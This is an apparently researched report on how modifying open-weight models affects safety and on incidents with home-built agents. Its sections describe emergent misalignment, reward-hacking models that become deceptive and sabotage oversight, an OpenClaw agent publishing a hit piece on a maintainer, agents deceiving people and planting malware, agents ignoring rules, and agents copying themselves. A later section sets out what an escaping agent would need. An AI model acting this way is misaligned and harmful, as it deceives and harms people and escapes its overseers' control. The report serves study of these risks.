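Most of these models are weak. About 41 per cent of the repositories hold models with three to eight billion parameters, which can run on a laptop and are far less capable than Kimi K3.1 Pro. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use such models, and classed a quarter of these applications as openly malicious. The other 1,232 could serve good or bad purposes, and are more relevant to accidents because many of their builders presumably mean no harm.

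### Harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety

Someone modifying a model can also weaken its refusals by accident. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues drew attention to this in 2023 with a paper on how fine-tuning compromises safety "even when users do not intend to". *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) summarises that paper and its successors as finding that even a small amount of innocent training data can make a model comply with harmful requests it would previously have declined. A likely reason is that the new examples contain no harmful requests, so the training doesn't reward the model for continuing to refuse them.

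*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins et al., 2026) starts from the observation that adapting a model to a user's task or preferred style can still compromise its safety. As the title suggests, the damage is hard to measure, because fine-tuning can also make a model less competent, and a confused model may give a harmful answer without any change in its aims. The average effect may be modest: *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a 2025 result in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by about 6.5 per cent in one common type of model.

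People who train a model to work as an agent usually reward it for finishing tasks, often with an automatic check, and the model may also learn to fool the check. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found that models that had learned to cheat in this way on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though not hostile in general. OpenAI later blamed the Hugging Face attack partly on similar training. A small firm could make the same mistake when training its own coding agent, even if it used only ordinary programming tasks.

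### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a surprising side effect of fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on a narrow task can begin to behave harmfully in many other areas, which they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. When they asked the model about other subjects, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity, although nothing like this was in the training data.

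The effect was strong but inconsistent. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the best-known figure, a misalignment rate of 20 per cent, comes from eight questions that the team picked afterwards because they had produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent, which is the better guide to how often such a model would go wrong.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also summarises controls that Betley's team ran. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so coding data alone was not the cause. A model fine-tuned on insecure code that the data presented as educational did not become misaligned either. The second control is more informative because the answers still contained flawed code, but the apparent intention was different. A teacher who asks for an example of a flaw gets what they wanted, whereas a customer who receives the same code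 without a warning has been cheated.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that fine-tuning on bad data can misalign a model even when the data isn't code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned. After training on bad car advice, for instance, it responded to a request for ways to make money fast by suggesting robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than absurd ones, and a modifier who checks a dataset by skimming it is more likely to miss them.

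But developers rarely fine-tune a model on thousands of wrong answers by accident. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, the effect depended on the share of incorrect ones. When they used data written by people rather than generated by a model, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. A firm whose dataset contains some unintentional errors therefore runs a much smaller risk than the headline experiment suggests.

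### Replications in open-weight models

GPT-4o is a closed model from 2024. Two larger studies from 2026 tested whether the effect also occurs in open-weight models, and their results seem at first to conflict.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the original result in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open-weight models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and gave both copies 240 unfinished sentences to complete. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure-code copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure-code copy wrote about tracking the person down with a gun. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their training runs, and three other models did in one of two.

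Training on bad medical advice had a much stronger effect than training on the code, and it misaligned all 12 models. This is partly to be expected, since a model that has learned to give patients reckless advice will do badly on questions about people's safety. Larger models changed more with both kinds of data, and the correlation between size and change was 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice.

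In a study published in November 2026, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and used 3,202 test items to measure eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, flattery, hostility to humans and help with dangerous weapons. They left out test items on the same subject as the training data to avoid counting what the models had been taught directly. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained matched copies on good answers to the same questions, and those copies barely changed.

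Their score divides the change in a model's rate of misbehaviour by the largest increase possible. If the rate was *r* before fine-tuning and *r′* afterwards, the score is (*r′* − *r*) / (1 − *r*). A model that deceived in 60 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning and 80 per cent afterwards would score 0.5, because its rate rose by 20 percentage points out of a possible 40.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception only |
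|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

*Average scores over 13 datasets, from Domingues and colleagues. The number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.*

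Deception rose in every model, though barely in Qwen3.8-27B, and it was the largest change for nine of the 13 datasets. Gemma-4-31B hardly changed overall but became clearly more deceptive. The scores make the changes look larger than they were, because the models already gave deceptive answers to between 46 and 70 per cent of these test items before any fine-tuning. For a model that started at 60 per cent, Gemma-4-31B's score of 0.425 would mean a rise to 77 per cent.

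This study found no clear link with model size. That conflicts less with Schreiber and Goldstein's finding than it seems to, because the study's largest model has 70 billion parameters, while their correlation for code came mainly from models above 200 billion. The choice of data also matters, because Domingues and colleagues averaged over several kinds of bad advice as well as insecure code, and their insecure-code dataset alone produced no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions. The small models that most modifiers use may therefore be fairly resistant to the insecure-code training in the original experiment but still develop emergent misalignment when trained on other data.

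The newest models in the table changed the least, which might mean that developers are getting better at preventing the effect. But Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left a large part of it untouched, so its near-zero score may be due more to the method than to the model. At the other end of the range, Ministral-3-14B lost almost seven percentage points of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment could be incompetence. Each score also rests on a single training run per dataset, which is a weakness because Schreiber and Goldstein's two runs often disagreed.

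A careful modifier can often avoid the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90 per cent of the new skill. Stopping early never worked for models trained on medical advice. Wang and colleagues also undid the damage from insecure code with about 200 good examples. But Domingues and colleagues cite work in which some repairs only hid the misalignment, so that the model passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled its training data.

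These remedies help only someone who looks for the problem, and the fraud-software firm did not.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

The leading explanation is that the model learns to play a different character. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into millions of "features", many of which match a recognisable idea. They looked for features that became more active after training on bad advice. Turning up the most important one, which they called the toxic persona, made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down in a misaligned model removed much of the bad behaviour. A reasoning model that they rewarded for insecure code sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona".

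OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, found that the same training also weakens features linked to the model's usual role as a helpful assistant. Turning the strongest of these back up brought misalignment below 1 per cent. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Turning up a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They then searched a million web documents from a pretraining dataset for text related to those features and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

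On this account, a model has been trained on text about many villains before anyone fine-tunes it. Thousands of examples of an assistant secretly cheating its customers fit a villain better than a helpful assistant, so fine-tuning on them strengthens the villain character, including its hostility to humanity.

A rival explanation is that fine-tuning wears away the good behaviour learned in post-training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues for this, and Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for it, since the models that were best aligned at the start deteriorated most. But they caution that those models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Domingues and colleagues consider the question unsettled because researchers have tested the rival explanations on different models and data.

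The danger of removing a model's refusals depends on how modification changes its behaviour. If good behaviours weaken together, removing refusals might also make the model less honest. If the model is instead adopting a character, removing refusals is dangerous mainly when the method leads the model to see itself as a villain.

### More obedient, or more dangerous?

There appears to be no published study that compares an open-weight model's deception, power-seeking and acceptance of shutdown before and after its refusals are removed, so the available evidence is indirect.

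Wang and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models with a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI never trained to refuse, using the same questions. The helpful-only model scored 7 per cent for misalignment, all from a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Its answers expressed no general hostility or wish to control people. If refusals were all that held back a malevolent model, the helpful-only version should have scored much worse.

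The result favours the view that a model without refusals is only more obedient. It also counts against the idea that emergent misalignment is mainly a loss of safety training, because the helpful-only model had no such training to lose and still became as misaligned as the standard version after fine-tuning on bad advice. But a model that never learned to refuse may differ from one whose refusals someone has removed. The test also used only chat questions, so it is weak evidence of how the model would act over many steps with access to a password.

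In a second experiment, however, Wang and colleagues rewarded two versions of the reasoning model o3-mini for giving bad answers, and the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the standard one. They suspect that the starting point matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers. A model without refusals could therefore be harmless at first but become misaligned more easily when someone else trains it. This is realistic because people download modified models to build on them.

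*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) directly compared models before and after modification, though it tested investment decisions rather than deception. It used two open-weight models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, and a version of each from which the same modifier had removed the refusals. Each model predicted whether 60 Warsaw-listed shares would rise or fall over 18 weeks, and together they made 21,600 decisions. No model refused the task, so removing only the refusals should have changed nothing.

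Both modified models became more optimistic. They predicted a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen, and they used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticise their own decisions. Stated confidence fell slightly in Gemma and rose clearly in Qwen. Neither modified model picked shares any better than its original.

This draft is by one independent researcher and covers two model families and one unusual task. It still shows that removing refusals can alter judgments unrelated to refusing, and that the side effects differ between models. An overly optimistic agent might take risks that the original model would have avoided, but someone would have to test that on risks other than share prices.

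The evidence suggests that removing a model's refusals usually makes it more obedient and slightly different in ways nobody intended, rather than hostile. The effect probably depends on how the refusals were removed. The fraud-software firm's four thousand answers explain frauds to people who asked about them, which resembles Betley's educational control, where no misalignment appeared. If the firm had trained the model to write convincing scam messages to victims, its dataset would have been more like Betley's insecure-code dataset.

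A model that never refuses can also cause accidents, because it may follow harmful instructions from the web pages, emails and other agents it encounters, as well as from its owner. A few of the agents in the Hugging Face attack refused to take part, but they might have joined in if someone had modified their model never to refuse.

### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that are hard to remove. Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved problems in five areas: choosing the training data, training models to resist tampering, testing models after tampering, releasing them in stages, and tracing where altered versions came from. Testing is the most obvious gap. As far as Casper and colleagues knew in March 2026, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported trying to fine-tune it for harm before release.

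One approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In a project called Deep Ignorance, Casper and others removed text on biological threats from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. According to *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, the models then did little better than chance on questions about biological risks and kept their general abilities. Even after further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the missing material, they still had much less of this knowledge than unfiltered models. The filtering increased the computation required by less than 1 per cent. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information that it found in a document or through a search tool.

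Another approach is to leave the knowledge in place and try to make the safeguards resist fine-tuning. Published figures for how well this works range from dozens to tens of thousands, but they don't all measure the same thing.

| Safeguard | Fine-tuning it withstands | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safety training and "unlearning" | Dozens of steps | Outside testers |
| Best tamper-resistant training | Several hundred steps | Outside testers |
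| Tamper-resistant training | Thousands or tens of thousands of examples | Often its own developers |
| Filtered pretraining data | Thousands of steps | Its own developers |

*Figures reported by Casper and colleagues.*

A training step usually covers many examples. Schreiber and Goldstein used 128 per step, so 10,000 examples make about 80 steps and 50,000 make about 390. Much of the gap between the developers' claims and the outside tests could therefore come from comparing steps with examples. Some of the gap is probably real, because an outsider can try attacks that the developer did not prepare for. In his talk, Casper put the limit for tamper-resistant training a little lower, at a couple of hundred steps, and said that filtering had improved resistance about tenfold, which fits the thousands of steps in the table.

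Needing this many training steps would not stop a determined person. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, although collecting suitable training data could be harder. But a safeguard that fails against an attacker could still prevent some accidents by careless modifiers. The fraud-software firm, for example, wants a working product, and it might give up or ask the developer for help if the usual method left the refusals intact or ruined the model's writing.

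Most of this work targets knowledge, which is a bigger limitation when it comes to accidents. Casper and colleagues report that filtering works for whole fields of science but does not build durable safeguards for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests. They also question how well it can separate offensive hacking from defensive security work. A model with no knowledge of biological weapons could still lie to its owner. Any model good enough at programming to be useful as an agent will also know a fair amount about breaking into computers.

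Work on a model's aims has barely begun. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good* also describes the most promising result, which comes from a project called Alignment Pretraining. Adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data lowered the models' misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent, while documents about misbehaving AI raised it. Adding the good examples in only the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so a developer could apply the method to a partly trained model. The result also fits Vetter and colleagues' finding about villains. If models learn bad characters from their training data, they may be able to learn better ones in the same way.

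The effect weakened after ordinary post-training but did not vanish. That is encouraging, but post-training by a developer that wants a well-behaved assistant is an easy test. A modifier's fine-tuning might push the score back up, and the 9 per cent figure does not show how far.

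## What have home-built agents done, and could one escape its owner?

A downloaded model does nothing until somebody runs it, and turning it into an agent takes free software and little skill. BabyAGI, one of the first popular agents, came from an investor named Nakajima, who told Fortune (2023) that software development was not his main job and that he was surprised when other developers started running the code.

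### How to build an agent at home

Many hobbyists in 2026 use OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to everything else an agent needs. The owner can choose a closed model and pay for each use, or run an open-weight model on their own machine. OpenClaw works in a loop: it sends the model a description of the situation, the model replies with an action, and OpenClaw carries it out and sends back the result.

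What the agent can do depends on its tools. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), OpenClaw can run commands on its host computer, control a web browser and exchange messages through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. The owner also gives it credentials, the passwords and keys that open an email account or a payment service.

A model keeps no memory between sessions, so OpenClaw stores the agent's memory in text files. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes files for the agent's personality, instructions, tools and owner, which the model rereads at every turn. The agent can edit all of them, including its own instructions. By default, OpenClaw also wakes the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist, so it can keep working while its owner is asleep.

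The damage such an agent can do depends largely on what its owner lets it access. When OpenClaw runs on its owner's everyday computer, it can by default use every file, password and account there, and agents tend to use the access they find. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) at Texas A&M University recreated an incident in which an OpenAI agent entered Australian government health portals. Five current models used the browser's saved sign-in to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 runs, and never entered it in 30 comparison runs without the hazard.

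Owners also decide how much the agent can spend. An agent that pays for each use of a closed model can get stuck in a useless loop and run up a bill. Owners can limit the loss by using a prepaid card instead of an account that tops itself up.

Some owners watch their agents so little that strangers can take them over. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* (January 2026) reported that over 1,800 OpenClaw installations open to the internet had leaked keys and other credentials. Security tester Jamieson O'Reilly warned that anyone who finds an exposed control panel can read every credential the agent uses and impersonate the owner (Krebs on Security, 2026).

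Home-built agents were less independent in early 2026 than their reputation suggested. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents rarely scheduled work for themselves and usually asked for instructions, even when told to act alone. Getting an agent to check email and respond when appropriate took days, because it kept answering messages it had already answered.

### ChaosGPT

In April 2023, someone asked an agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* describes it as a modified version of Auto-GPT, a free agent program, running GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official interface. Auto-GPT normally needed its user's permission to continue as it worked. Its developer warned against "continuous mode", which removes that check, but ChaosGPT's makers turned the mode on,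 according to Gridinsoft's *Strange Enthusiasts Asked ChaosGPT to Destroy Humanity and Establish World Domination*.

The agent looked up nuclear weapons and tried to recruit other agents. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'*, its only effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

Few instructions could be worse, but this one did no damage because the model was too weak to act on it. OpenAI could also have closed the account at any time. Someone who gave the same instruction, even as a joke, to a capable open-weight model on their own hardware would have neither protection.

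### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

By 2026, an agent with a harmless assignment could do more harm than ChaosGPT had. Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. Its volunteers were struggling with poor code contributions from AI agents, so they required a human who understood the changes to vouch for each one. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, explains this in a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026).

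In February 2026, Shambaugh turned down a small speed improvement from an OpenClaw agent using the account name MJ Rathbun. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh (Willison, 2026). In the post, which was about 1,100 words long, the agent accused Shambaugh of prejudice and gatekeeping.

The owner later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the owner's statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on The Shamblog. The owner had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work, as a kind of social experiment. When the agent reported a comment, the owner usually told it to reply without asking. The owner claimed not to have read the attack before the agent posted it. After the agent passed on the complaints, the owner told it to act more professionally.

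The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh points out that nothing in the file resembles a jailbreak.

The damage was to Shambaugh's reputation. In a follow-up post, which the AI Incident Database (2026) reproduces, Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the online comments took the agent's side. The news site Ars Technica then ran an article with quotations that Shambaugh had never written, and Shambaugh suspected that an AI had invented them. The agent published an apology but left the attack online, and the owner kept it running for another six days. Its account became inactive around the time Shambaugh asked the owner to shut the agent down.

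Nobody has established why the agent did it. Shambaugh gives 75 per cent odds that it acted without direction, 20 per cent that the owner ordered or approved the attack, and 5 per cent that a human wrote it or prompted it by hand. The agent had been active for 59 hours without a break and wrote its long posts faster than a person could, which supports the first explanation. But the owner is anonymous and has released no logs. In a statement, the owner wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably leaving out a "not".

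Even if the agent acted alone, the owner may have written the combative personality file, or the agent may have made it more combative by editing it. The owner could not say when the line about not standing down appeared. The owner had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent was doing.

### Deleted emails and a lost fortune

Most accidents are more ordinary. Wang, Alam and colleagues describe an OpenClaw assistant whose owner had told it only to suggest which emails to delete. Models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the assistant condensed its record of the conversation and lost that instruction. It then deleted more than 200 emails. In another case, an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet sent away $441,000 after a mix-up over the unit of a token amount.

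Shapira and colleagues describe a two-week trial in which twenty researchers tried to break OpenClaw agents. One agent, Ash, ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. A researcher who was not its owner asked Ash to keep a secret, then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When the researcher kept pressing, Ash offered to reset its whole email set-up, which it called the "nuclear" option, and did so after the researcher confirmed twice. Ash lost access to its mail and never properly checked whether the secret was gone.

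The team was looking for examples of failure, so the trial did not measure how common such failures are. The team also ignored OpenClaw's advice not to let strangers talk to an agent directly.

### Misalignment or mistake?

These incidents have different causes, and only one is a plausible case of misalignment.

| Likely cause | Incident | How clear is the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's bad instruction | ChaosGPT | Clear, because the owner set the goal |
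| Plain error | Deleted emails; wallet transfer | Fairly clear |
| Outside manipulation | Ash's email reset | Clear, because the researchers kept logs, though the agent's response was out of proportion |
| Misalignment | MJ Rathbun | Disputed |

Larger collections of incidents also contain more errors than rebellions. Wang, Alam and colleagues examined 199 agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026, of which 72 had caused real harm outside a test. Only two of the 72 involved prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something the agent reads, and 62 had no attacker. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target, such as a live database instead of a test copy (23), and having the authority to do something drastic without a check (21). The causes closest to misalignment were going beyond the task (10) and ignoring an explicit rule (7), which together account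 for about a quarter of the 72. The incidents include accidents at companies as well as at home.

Research on OpenClaw has focused on attacks. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tested OpenClaw and similar agents in more than 1,200 rounds of hostile interaction, and most of the benchmarks that *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reviews also test attacks. One of the evaluation's findings also matters for accidents: the agents often treated scanning a network or listing its open ports as ordinary troubleshooting, though these are also the first steps of a break-in.

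Wang, Alam and colleagues tested whether the reported causes of incidents were the real ones. They built 108 offline replications, nearly all with a control version that lacked only the hazard. One is based on a coding agent that wiped a company's live database in 2025. In the replication, the software's tests use the live database, so an agent that runs them deletes live records. Across all the replications, five current models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 per cent of runs with the hazard, and in at most 1 per cent of runs without it.

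Better models make fewer of these mistakes. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12 per cent of runs on the 63 replications it could complete, compared with 15 to 35 per cent for the other five models. None of those five repeated the wallet transfer in the main tests, but Llama-3.1-8B, an older model small enough to run on a laptop, did. A hobbyist who runs a small model to save money may therefore still encounter mistakes that the leading companies have fixed.

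Misalignment is less likely to disappear as models become more competent. In a simulation of how the Hugging Face attack began, the same team told agents not to message one another. Of the 50 agents that lacked a key they needed, 39 asked for it on a shared message board anyway.

In many cases the cause remains unknown. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 public reports of agent-related events. They marked the AI's causal role as debatable in 113 (23 per cent). In 390, the sources did not describe how the safeguards had performed, and they could not establish what access the agent's tools had in any of the 487. Without that information, an outsider often can't tell whether an agent pursued the wrong aim or had been given the wrong credentials.

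Full logs don't always establish why an agent acted as it did, either. *Deviant Machines* (2026) describes how Anthropic first explained several of its own incidents mainly as operational failures, partly because the models had said they were in a simulation. Six weeks later, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards believing this. MJ Rathbun's owner had a few text files to work from, whereas Anthropic had records of its agents' reasoning and staff to study them.

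### Breaking in, breaking out and escaping

None of the hobbyists' agents described here escaped, and MJ Rathbun's owner could have switched it off at any point. In October 2026 Sourbut, who writes about AI safety, distinguished between breaking in, breaking out and full escape. An agent breaks in when it gains access to a computer it has no right to use, and breaks out when it leaves the environment meant to confine it. Full escape is much harder, because the agent has to keep running somewhere its owner can't shut it down.

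The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke out of their own environment and into Hugging Face's systems, but they still depended on OpenAI's computers. A home-built agent often doesn't need to break out, because its owner has already given it internet access. To escape fully, it would need a copy of a model, a computer to run it on, money to pay for that computer unless it hijacks one, and a way to avoid being shut down.

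Getting a copy of the model is the easiest part of escaping for an agent built on open weights, whereas an agent built on a closed model would have to steal the weights from the model's developer. An agent could also move without copying the model, by copying its memory and instruction files, which are tiny, to another machine and continuing to pay a company to run the model. That company could still cut it off, but an agent that used several companies, as MJ Rathbun did, would be harder to stop.

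Money and accounts are harder to get. Renting a server with one A100, a data-centre chip that can run a small capable model, costs $1 to $2 an hour, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). To cover that, the student's web shop would have to earn between $730 and $1,460 a month after its other costs. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues had to give their agents a lot of help just to register for email accounts.

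Frontier agents have since tried to deceive people for such purposes. In a 2026 test by AISI, agents attempting a cybersecurity challenge took unapproved actions on the open internet. Scientific American reports that an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and one running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took a couple. The agents created fake identities and tried to trick people into adding malware to an open-source project, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*.

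An agent may avoid shutdown without trying if its owner isn't paying attention. The student who has gone hiking for a week can't stop the agent, whether or not it tries to hide. To escape for longer, the agent would probably need several copies on machines with different owners, so that no single owner could switch them all off.

### Can agents copy themselves?

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research published a test in which they told an agent to break into a second computer, copy a model and its software there, and start the copy. They counted a run as successful if the copy answered questions. Agents running on closed models could not copy their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model.

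| Model running the agent | Took full control of the target | Copied the weights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 58% | 56% | 33% |

*Share of runs that reached each stage, leaving out runs in which the model refused. From Air and colleagues.*

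The Claude models could already break into the target in 2025, and most of their later progress was in moving the weights and getting the copy to run. Qwen3.6-27B still failed to break in during four runs out of ten. When it got in, it almost always copied the weights but often failed to start the copy.

The copies could also copy themselves. The team gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada, and within 2 hours and 41 minutes it had spread to three more machines, in the United States, Finland and India. No human intervened, and each machine had a different security flaw.

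The targets were deliberately easy, however. Each had a single simple flaw, no active defences and a password stored where the agent could find it. The team also told the agent which machine to attack and made sure the machine had suitable chips. Air and colleagues think that finding and breaking into such machines on the internet would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. They did not test whether an agent could earn money or keep a copy alive for weeks.

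Earlier tests covered separate parts of the problem. Air and colleagues cite RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a more than 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. An older Qwen model copied itself in 70 per cent of runs when it already had access to the target. Scores on AISI's measure of self-replication ability rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.

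These figures all measure ability, and an agent that could copy itself might never try. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests. But Air and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which over half the models tried to replicate when operating conditions put them under pressure and they had access to a group of servers. The student's agent, with its server about to lapse, would be in a similar position. Tests like that can produce behaviour that never occurs in ordinary use, so *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looks for evidence in real incidents.

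Refusals prevented many of the attempts. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its first 124 runs, though describing the task as a hacking contest could get the model to comply. The fraud-software firm's version of a model might not refuse at all.

### Where an escaped copy could run

A copy also needs somewhere to run, and size matters a great deal. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, as Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reports. SemiAnalysis lists its weights as using a four-bit format. A byte is eight bits, so the weights alone take up

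2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

A common type of AI server has eight chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,128 gigabytes in total. Kimi K3's weights exceed that by roughly 270 gigabytes. Ten such chips would just hold the weights, but the model also needs memory for the text it is working on, so in practice it would take two servers. A single server with newer chips of 288 gigabytes each could hold it. Kimi K3 uses only a small part of its network for each word, which saves computation but not much memory, because the part it needs keeps changing. Someone could keep some of the weights in slower, ordinary memory, but the model would run much more slowly.

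| Model | Size of weights | Hardware | Rent per month | Time to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, at 16 bits | 54 GB | One A100 | $730–1,460 | 7 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 119 GB | Two H100s | $3,650–5,840 | 16 minutes |
| Kimi K3, at 4 bits | 1,400 GB | Sixteen 141 GB chips | about $29,000–47,000 | 3 hours |

*Rents for the Qwen models use the hourly prices given by Air and colleagues. The rent for Kimi K3 assumes the same price per chip as for an H100, which is probably too low. Copying times assume a connection of one gigabit per second.*

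An escaped copy of Kimi K3 could therefore run only on a large amount of expensive hardware, mostly in data centres, so investigators would have relatively few places to look. It would have to pay a large monthly bill or take over chips whose owner would probably notice that they were in use.

An agent that runs on a smaller model could hide on many more computers. At four bits per parameter, Qwen3.6-27B takes up about 13.5 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card. But it is much worse at hacking than the best models, so for now an agent can't be both highly capable and easy to hide. That may change soon. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models for consumer graphics cards were catching up with the frontier within a year. If that continues, a gaming computer could run a model about as capable as Kimi K3 by the middle of 2027.

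The student's agent copied itself to a supplier's machine, probably an ordinary office server without a chip suitable for running the model. The copy could keep its memory and instructions there, but it would need a model running somewhere else. If the model ran on the student's rented server, the copy would stop working when the rent ran out. If it ran on a paid service, the copy would last until the card ran out of money, unless the shop had started to make a profit.

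## When would one careless actor's failure become a catastrophe?

A careless actor's accident becomes a catastrophe only if the system can do enormous damage, its owner loses control of it and nobody else stops it in time. Systems from developers who trail the frontier probably can't do that much damage yet, since even Kimi K3 needed direction and initial access to attack a poorly defended business network. But these developers are only a few months behind, so thousands of people may soon have systems that can.

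### A simple model

Suppose that *N* actors each run a system that could cause a catastrophe if nobody stopped it. Each actor has a chance *p* per year of an accident in which the system escapes its owner. Other people contain a share *c* of these accidents, meaning that they stop the escaped system before it causes a catastrophe. One actor's yearly chance of an uncontained accident is then *p*(1 − *c*). If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one uncontained accident among all *N* actors is

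*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *c*))ᴺ.

Nobody has measured *p* or *c*, so the numbers in this table are only illustrative.

| Group | *N* | *p* | *c* | Chance of at least one uncontained accident in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 5 | 1% | 0 | 4.9% |
| Followers | 2,000 | 0.1% | 0 | 86% |
| Followers | 2,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 63% |
| Followers | 2,000 | 0.1% | 90% | 18% |
| Followers | 2,000 | 0.1% | 99% | 2.0% |

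The leaders have a higher *p* because each runs far more agents and works with newer, less familiar systems. Their *c* is zero, assuming nobody has a stronger system that could stop theirs.

Without containment, the followers are far more dangerous than the leaders, even though each follower is ten times less likely to have an accident. The two groups are equally dangerous when containment (*c*) is about 97.5 per cent, and at 99 per cent the followers are less dangerous.

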